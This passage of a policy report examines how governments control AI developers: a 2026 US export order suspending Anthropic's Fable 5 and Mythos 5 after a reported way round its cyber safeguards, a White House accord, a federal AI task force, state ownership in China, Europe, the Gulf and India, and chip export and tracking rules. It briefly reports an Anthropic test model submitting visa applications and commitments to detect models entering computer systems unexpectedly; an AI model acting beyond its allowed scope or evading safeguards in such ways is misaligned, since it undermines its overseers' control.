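The government's next action against Anthropic affected far more people. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, the company received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it to a much smaller group of users.

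The Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers. These powers apply inside the United States because the "deemed exports" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. The order therefore covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, as well as customers abroad. According to the National Law Review, it was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

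Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that officials had not ordered it to shut the models down for everyone. But many requests come from a customer's own software, which may pass on work from hundreds of employees, contractors or automated agents. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone behind those requests, and a single mistake could have been an illegal export. Its other models remained available.

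The government was concerned that someone had found a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for cyber work, which could give the public access to abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for approved customers. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the official's remarks and adds that the warning about the safeguards apparently came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power.

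Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence. The order may still have been justified, because even a narrow flaw can be serious if it exposes a dangerous ability, and a short delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. But the government had published no test or threshold for deciding when a model was too dangerous, so outsiders could not check its judgment or easily tell whether the earlier quarrel had influenced it.

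Transformer argues that officials wanted to block the model for everyone and used export controls because they had no direct power to do so. The officials' earlier request for a pause supports this interpretation, as does their stated aim of keeping the model locked down, which would make little sense if they were worried only about foreigners. On Transformer's view, the order created a licensing system without a law behind it, because companies now have to consider whether Washington will let them keep selling a new model.

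The government then let more than 100 US institutions use the restricted technology again, and lifted the order on 30 June after 18 days, roughly as long as the official had predicted. The courts had little part in this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main source of the Commerce Department's powers in this area, exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it cannot easily argue that an order was arbitrary, which was one of the arguments Anthropic won in California. The order's practical effects limited the government more than the law did, because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, and so each day of the order also deprived US businesses of a tool they were paying for.

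### Requests and shareholdings

OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Sam Altman complied but objected to the government "picking the customers". His complaint concerns competition as well as safety, since a firm with early access to a better model gains an advantage over competitors that have to wait. A company may legally refuse a request, but it has less reason to do so when the government can then issue an order like the one Anthropic received.

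In August 2025 the government also agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, the largest US manufacturer of processors, for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. The stake is a weak tool for directing what Intel builds, because it comes with no board seat and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But Trump may not need votes to influence the company. Two weeks before the deal he publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and he dropped the demand after they met.

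OpenAI and the government have reportedly also discussed a federal stake in OpenAI. If the terms were like those of the government's stake in Intel, the public would gain if OpenAI prospered, but the government would get no formal say over OpenAI's models.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor their models' abilities, to work with outside auditors and to create an independent committee to supervise the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. More than a month later his administration still had not said how it would check whether the companies complied, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

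Officials met six signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the former xAI. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will detect models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. The companies will choose and pay the auditors themselves, and will only "aim to" have their independent committees meet by the end of January.

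### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, in early October. He prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so the name does not limit the task force to AI far beyond human ability. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He leads it with Emil Michael from the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; and Scott Kupor, whom Trump chose that year to run the federal personnel office. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

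The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and how to control models and hold companies accountable. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government about hacks, safeguard failures and other problems. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the leaders said they would not tolerate late reports, but their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The first incident they dealt with involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

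In November the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This makes sense if companies would otherwise hide their failures, but it also reduces the penalty for causing one. The Justice Department set up a related task force to coordinate its AI cases. Prosecutors should notify it, when asked, before they bring charges in such cases, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department also wants to promote AI development "without burdensome regulation". By early December the Super Intelligence Force had produced a charter, a request for a report, plans for a reporting system and advice on liability, none of which legally obliges a company to change how it develops AI.

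The government has become less able to examine models. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Supporters of the change think it might bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings. An independent centre would be especially useful in a dispute like the one in June, when the government and the developer disagreed about how serious a flaw was.

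### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They took at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, according to an early count by Novak in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*. The new Congress meets in January 2027, so the elections have not yet changed what the government can do to AI companies.

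Democrats will then control the committees that can summon executives and demand documents. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), they are likely to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. They will also have more influence over budgets, including the testing centre's. But they cannot pass an AI law over Trump's veto by themselves, because an override takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if Democrats won every race still undecided in Novak's count, they would have 56 senators and 277 representatives. New legal powers over AI companies would therefore need support from Republicans or Trump.

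### Stopping a model and shaping one

The government has shown that, without a new law, it can stop the sale of a frontier model within hours and remove a supplier from federal agencies within days. There is much less evidence that it can make a company build something different. It tried hardest to change a company's behaviour in the Pentagon dispute, but Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the threat of losing contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

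The government had some success as a customer. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. A large buyer can influence the terms on which companies sell their models, as long as several of them have models good enough to buy. This influence weakens when one company has something the buyer particularly wants, as it did when agencies turned to Mythos in April. Negotiating over terms of use also does not change what companies choose to train.

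These events only partly fit Cheng and Katzke's expectation that officials would try the least drastic measure first. In June officials asked for a pause before issuing an order, but in February they went from a contract dispute to a government-wide ban in three days. Lin found no record that they had considered milder options, although the appeals court accepted that none would have worked.

The government has not successfully directed AI companies, but that may be only because it has barely tried. It has not publicly ordered a company to train a particular model, and no court has ruled on whether the Defense Production Act would allow such an order. Even if it did, officials would need enough technical knowledge to specify what they wanted and check that they had received it, which would be difficult with such a small testing centre.

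## How do China, Europe, the Gulf states and India organise AI development?

Other governments have gone further than the United States in paying for AI, and some own a large part of the industry. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation begins with subsidies, shareholdings and control over the supply of computing power, and so has already begun in most of the world. That definition covers almost every country with an AI policy, so the table compares China, Europe, the Gulf states and India by who owns the industry, who decides what to build and who gets access first.

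| | Who owns the companies and data centres | Who decides what to build | Who gets access first |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Mostly private founders and investors, with growing state minority stakes; state firms own part of the compute | Founders, within limits on chips, content and foreign deals | Paying customers and the industries that state plans favour |
| European Union | Private companies, joined by governments in some consortia | The consortia, within the rules of a public tender | Researchers, public bodies and small firms, for the computing time that governments buy |
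| Gulf states | Sovereign wealth funds and companies that members of the ruling families chair | Rulers choose the sites and scale, US partners supply the leading models | US companies that rent the capacity, and Gulf governments |
| India | Private companies | Companies, after the state has picked which to support | The chosen developers, and then users of Indian languages |

### China's instruments

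Private companies develop most of China's leading models. DeepSeek, the best known of these companies, took no outside money until 2026, and its founder, the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, controlled 89.5% of it. The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach "state steering". Officials can influence private companies in so many ways that they seldom need to own them.

The largest state investor in this field is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. In 2024 it raised $47 billion from the finance ministry, local governments and state banks to invest in chipmaking equipment and materials. Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the fund was negotiating to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, which would have been the fund's first public investment in a developer of language models. *DeepSeek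 closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share of the $7 billion or more himself, and that the top outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL rather than the Big Fund.

A few months later, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) in its second funding round, with about 27% coming from state capital, up from 2% in the first, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The state's contribution rose from about $150 million to more than $4 billion. These percentages are shares of the money raised, and the state's ownership share of DeepSeek must be much smaller. The new investors include the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, according to company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial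 Investors in New Fundraiser*. Local governments invest too. In March 2025, funds from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, another model developer.

Golden shares cost the state much less. In April 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar body bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Both purchases gave officials a say in companies that distribute news and video, so they are better evidence of state control over content than over AI research. The state's 2026 investment in DeepSeek is far larger, but shareholders have no veto unless they negotiate one.

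Since August 2023, every company that wants to sell AI services to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its models with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. A technical standard published in 2024 sets out the tests. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The rules exempt models that a company or institute develops but does not offer to the public, so a developer can train any model it likes and deals with the regulator only when it wants to release one. Chinese companies know the procedure in advance, whereas Anthropic did not when the US government stopped the sale of Fable 5.

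China's national computing network began in 2022 as the "East Data, West Computing" plan. The plan set up eight hubs, several of them in western provinces where electricity is cheap, and officials wanted the hubs to host at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. The five-year plan that began in 2026 adds government purchases of computing services, leasing, and national "dispatch", in which a central system sends work to wherever there is spare capacity. The state also presses the companies it owns to build more computing capacity. Officials could use the network to favour particular developers while chips are scarce, though large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have their own data centres.

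Beijing has also told companies which chips not to buy. In August 2025 officials discouraged them from ordering the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. A month later the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the Financial Times reported. In November Reuters reported that state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese chips. By May 2026 Huawei's sales of AI chips in China had overtaken Nvidia's, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*. US export rules account for part of that change, so it is hard to tell how much the guidance achieved. The guidance also pushes companies towards Chinese processors, which are at least two generations behind.

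China's limits on AI researchers' travel and on sales of AI companies protect expertise that money and chips cannot replace. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, even though Manus had already moved from China to Singapore. jhallard saw researchers' ability to leave as the main protection for US companies, and such measures weaken it.

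### Does Beijing direct research or deployment?

The evidence of state direction is stronger for deployment than for research. Companies have to register an AI service when they offer it to the public. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the government's main plan for using AI across the economy, sets numerical targets for adoption, including 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027. In research, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has kept his own goal. He repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). If DeepSeek answered to a ministry, he would more likely have promised products for industry.

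The Cairo Review offers a reason for this restraint. Frontier research in China depends on young engineers, competition between cities and companies, and contact with researchers abroad. A takeover could therefore drive staff away, as in jhallard's US scenario, and extra computing power might not make up for the loss. The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry. Such work would be secret, however, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

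The best evidence that Beijing does try to direct research is a Financial Times report that officials encouraged DeepSeek, after its success in January 2025, to train its next model on Huawei's processors. The training runs kept failing for technical reasons, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The company has since said that its V4 model is optimised to run on a Huawei chip. Officials therefore influenced DeepSeek's research, but when their preference would have stopped the work, they gave way, or at least DeepSeek did not comply.

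Beijing seems to direct how companies deploy AI and to limit the inputs to research, while leaving the research mostly to the companies. Growing state investment in DeepSeek could change this. The Cairo Review predicts firmer control if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, if war threatened over Taiwan, or if US companies crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms. Even then, it predicts, officials would start with tighter licences, compulsory access and control of computing power, and would leave formal ownership until last.

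### Public money for European data centres

The European Union has few companies near the frontier, and private investors own them. The best known is France's Mistral. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment, bought about 11% of it for €1.3 billion in September 2025. European governments have focused on computing power instead. They support 19 "AI factories", computing centres attached to public supercomputers. The European Commission put public investment in these factories at €10 billion in early 2025.

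Gigafactories are meant to be several times larger. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and its members buy supercomputers, invited bids for up to seven of them. The funding comes in two phases, and national governments must match the EU's contribution, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026).

| | Smaller gigafactories | Larger gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
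| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money in phase one, each | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money in phase two, each | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Final size | At least 3 times the leading AI factory | At least 4 times the leading AI factory |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The EU would pay up to €1 billion in phase one and €5 billion overall. National governments would bring the public total to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. An earlier plan included twice as much public money, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*.

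Governments promise in advance to buy computing time, and the consortium uses that promise to attract lenders and investors. The governments will not own the gigafactories through this scheme, but in some bids a government is also a partner. Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica, the builder ACS and the software company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Foreign companies, including American ones, may also join, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026).

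The intended users are researchers, public bodies and businesses, with start-ups and small firms as the main focus, according to the launch announcement by EuroHPC JU (2026). EU institutions do not choose which models these users train. But public money covers only about a third of the planned cost, and the private investors will want paying customers, so the policy can guarantee priority only for the computing hours that governments have bought.

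In 2025 EuroHPC received 76 non-binding proposals for AI gigafactories at 60 sites in 16 countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. But by 22 October 2026 no one had bid for the contracts, and the deadline was moved from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC then gave bidders for the smaller sites until February, to let member states finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 25 November it moved the deadline for the larger sites to the end of December. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the project, called the first delay very regrettable and blamed the difficulty of getting several countries and companies to cooperate on projects worth billions,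 according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

Eighteen of the 27 EU governments have together pledged about €3 billion for AI gigafactories, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico. They would need another €2 billion to match the EU's full contribution. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for such a commitment. Most of the EU's own share depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which politicians have yet to agree.

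Participants in the bidding also doubt that enough customers exist. Few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to anonymous industry sources in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The sources complain that the rules divide capacity equally between training and inference, when customers want about 30% for training and 70% for inference. Participants have a motive to exaggerate their doubts, since the Commission might respond with better terms, but the lack of bids in October makes those doubts easier to believe.

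Even if it is completed on time, the project would be modest by US standards. Each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). That minimum is half the number xAI's Colossus held in March 2025, though newer chips can do much more computation than older ones. The Commission expects to award contracts in early 2027, and winners will then have up to 18 months to begin operating. Most of the chips will be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the supply.

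### Sovereign wealth in the Gulf

In the Gulf, the state is usually the investor, and there is little separation between the state and the ruling family. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 founded the investment company MGX in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, chairs both MGX and G42. In Saudi Arabia, the Public Investment Fund owns Humain, an AI company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 and chairs.

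These funds invest in the US AI industry as well as in development at home. MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and was one of the first four shareholders in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of data centres in the United States. Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025. These holdings bring profits and good connections, but they do not let Gulf governments decide which models American companies train.

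The rulers can own the data centres outright. In May 2025 G42 and its US partners announced a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus's first large project, Stargate UAE, is to reach 1 gigawatt, more than three times what Colossus drew in early 2025, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. Humain agreed to buy several hundred thousand chips from Nvidia over five years, and later announced a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI. Completing these plans depends on US export licences.

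Gulf rulers can decide quickly how much to build and where, but they have less influence over what runs in the data centres. Research institutes in Abu Dhabi have produced open-weight models such as Falcon, and Humain develops models for Arabic, but US companies supply the strongest models and will use much of the computing power to serve their own customers in the region. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on AI sovereignty, points out that the owner of a facility may still depend on a supplier's software, updates and prices. The Gulf states are the clearest case of this because they own more of their AI infrastructure than most governments, yet a few US companies and officials could stop much of it from growing.

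### India's subsidised chips and the Sarvam stake

India's government spends less and mostly supports private companies. It approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. Private cloud companies supply the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for the developers and researchers it selects.

One of the selected companies is Sarvam AI of Bengaluru, founded in 2023. It builds models for Indian languages and sells to banks, insurers, government services and the armed forces. The government has allocated it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*. OpenAI was using more than 400 times that much computing power at the end of 2025.

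In mid-2026 the Economic Times reported that the state might receive 1–2% of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing. The government would not pay cash for the shares. Sarvam would instead cover the value of the computing by issuing convertible instruments, a kind of debt that turns into shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The conversion would accompany a $300 million funding round, led by the Indian IT company HCLTech, that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. At that price the stake would be worth $15–30 million. Das's *Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms* reports that one of Sarvam's founders said in July that the company was open to the state owning a stake.

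A stake of that size gives the state a share of any profit and almost no control. The underlying dispute is whether the government should choose a national champion. In *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*, Jaspreet Bindra, who runs the firm AI & Beyond, says state shareholdings can be justified where scarce computing power greatly reduces a company's risk, but should be rare, and that shared infrastructure should come first. Harish Mehta, a founder of India's software industry association, goes further in the Hindustan Times, saying India has already lost the race to build large language models. Like jhallard, he thinks most of a model's value lies in researchers who can leave.

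Kalash shares Thierer's concern that a state will protect a company it partly owns, and recommends holding the shares in a separate public fund with limited voting rights. The government would have a conflict of interest over Sarvam even if it owned no shares, because it already gives the company chips, buys its services and regulates its competitors. Ministers would also be more embarrassed by the failure of a company they had picked to represent the country than by a loss of $30 million.

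### Which national features decide the form?

Dependence on foreign chips does not seem to determine who owns the industry. Europe, India and the Gulf states all rely on US designs, yet their arrangements range from tenders to outright state ownership. Dependence does affect how much that ownership is worth, because a supplier's government can delay the next delivery. China is the only one of the four that makes enough chips to tell its companies to refuse American ones, and it still loses performance by doing so.

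Domestic capital matters more, especially capital that a few people can commit. The EU is far richer than the Gulf states, but its money is split between 27 national budgets and private savings, and no single official can spend it. A Gulf ruler can quickly direct a sovereign fund to invest billions. India has neither such a fund nor a large budget, which helps explain why its government asks for shares in exchange for a subsidy it was already giving.

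Ownership traditions help explain why these governments chose different policy instruments. Gulf governments have long owned the oil and the companies that grew from it. China has had state banks and telephone companies alongside private technology firms for decades. The EU restricts aid to individual companies, and buying computing time through an open tender fits those rules. The Sarvam plan has some precedent in India, where the government already owns small parts of start-ups indirectly through its development banks.

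Checks on the executive mainly affect what a government can force people to do. Chinese officials can discourage a researcher from travelling without defending the decision in an independent court. In Europe, the Commission could not make the Dutch government contribute. But strong checks do not always slow a government down, as the US order on Fable 5 showed.

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, because there are as many possible causes as cases and the causes overlap. In the Gulf, state capital, a tradition of state ownership and weak checks on rulers occur together, so comparing these four cases cannot show which cause matters most. The EU is also not a single state, and the evidence on China is uneven. Tran warns in a similar comparison that missing evidence about a feature of a country's institutions does not prove that the feature is absent.

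Like the Gulf states, Norway has great oil wealth and one of the world's largest sovereign funds, but its elected parliament requires the fund to invest abroad. The fund holds shares in US technology companies and does not build data centres at home. Public wealth alone therefore does not lead to state-owned AI, and the rules about who may spend it probably matter at least as much.

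## How far can a state control computing power?

A government can put pressure on AI companies most easily through their chips, whether it owns the companies, funds them or only regulates them. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them, unlike ideas or copies of a file. TSMC produces roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and three firms make most of the memory used with them, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. A government therefore only has to watch a handful of factories to track new chips, but finding chips that companies have already sold is much harder.

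A government can try to control who buys chips, who rents them and where they end up. Within its own borders, it can also decide whose computing jobs they run.

### Export licences

Exporters must apply for a licence to ship chips above US performance thresholds to restricted countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, presumes refusal for some applications and judges others on their merits. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with US technology, including chips TSMC makes in Taiwan.

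The United States first imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. One of the tests was how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so a designer could avoid the controls by slowing that connection. A year later the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped this test and added a limit on "performance density", to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains.

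In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing to most of the world. Its AI diffusion rule covered chips and the weights of certain closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The rule sorted countries into three tiers. It exempted 18 trusted countries from caps on computing power and capped about 150 others, according to Zipp's *The Final Countdown* (2025). Most of the 150 were limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips up to 2027. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out.

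The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came only in November 2026 and also removed the control on model weights.

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the rules for China itself. It no longer presumes that it will refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100, or for chips of similar or lower performance. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that the sale will not delay any US order or take factory capacity from US customers. An independent US laboratory must test samples. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers.

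Actual sales seem to have been small. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In November it said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

### Checks on who rents the chips

Chinese companies can avoid needing a licence by renting chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress expects this remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

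It changed its position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies from China or another embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 0.4% of the number of chips Colossus held in early 2025. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to such customers. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

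To enforce this, BIS relies on what cloud companies know about their customers. A chip supplier must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Suppliers also need licences to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. They don't need a licence if the recipient has a US parent company, but must then send BIS monthly reports of what they shipped and to whom, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

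The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over rented computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS had thought it needed a new statute. The rule also appears to allow smaller rentals from several unconnected data centres. These would be more useful for running models than for training them, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share a workload.

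### Finding a chip after its sale

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 is of the same order of magnitude, although it uses a different unit and period. Both estimates come from statistical models. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, but these give only a minimum, and the models estimate the rest. Feldgoise says nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden. If 90% is hidden, the total is five times as large as if 50% is.

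Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of AI chips. Several researchers and members of Congress want every exported AI chip to be traceable instead. In the method CSET prefers, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures the round trip time of the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but would need another device to impersonate the chip to make it seem nearer.

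CSET compared five ways to check a chip's location and found that only physical inspections and timed signals were accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signals did. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that a software-only version of the signal check was feasible and relatively cheap. But officials must still investigate any alert. BIS has so few resources that it has found smuggling almost impossible to suppress, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

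Even an accurate location does not show who is renting the chip, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. That is a good reason to add checks on customers, but not to abandon location checks, since a smuggled chip is usually outside every other form of control.

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The department could choose signals, periodic audits or other methods. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) objects that the bill does not require audits to be unannounced, so an owner could cover up missing or misused chips before the auditors arrived.

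The chip industry's association called the bill's chip-tracking requirement "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to run software that can track its chips, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

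By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. It was not yet law. The same package included the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200.

### Who gets the chips when there are too few

In 2024 and 2025, electricity was the most common limit on building AI data centres. By May 2026 it was chip production, according to CNAS. TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest AI chips, had been running at or above planned capacity since late 2025, and new factories take two to four years to build. Memory was also short. The stacked memory that AI chips use needs three to four times as many silicon wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones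 and laptops.

Manufacturers had reason to be cautious about expanding. After the pandemic, they added capacity to meet duplicate orders from customers, and lost money when the demand disappeared. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as spending on AI took off. Because of the shortage, renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier.

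When a factory's output is fixed for years, selling to one customer deprives another, and the companies that go without have a reason to ask the government to change who is served first. One attempt, the Gain AI Act of 2025, would have let US companies buy AI chips before China could, but Nvidia, with the White House's backing, got it removed from that year's defence bill. The H200 rule required exporters to certify that sales to China would not reduce supply to US customers, though CNAS doubts that any company could credibly do so. When H200 approvals stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved its H200 capacity at TSMC to its newer Vera Rubin chips, for which US companies had already placed orders.

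CNAS concludes that the United States should refuse to sell chips to China and keep exporting them to allies, where American companies run most of the data centres. The supply argument against selling to China is convincing only while the shortage lasts. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, although the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. Once the shortage ends, opponents of sales would have to base their case on what China might do with the chips.

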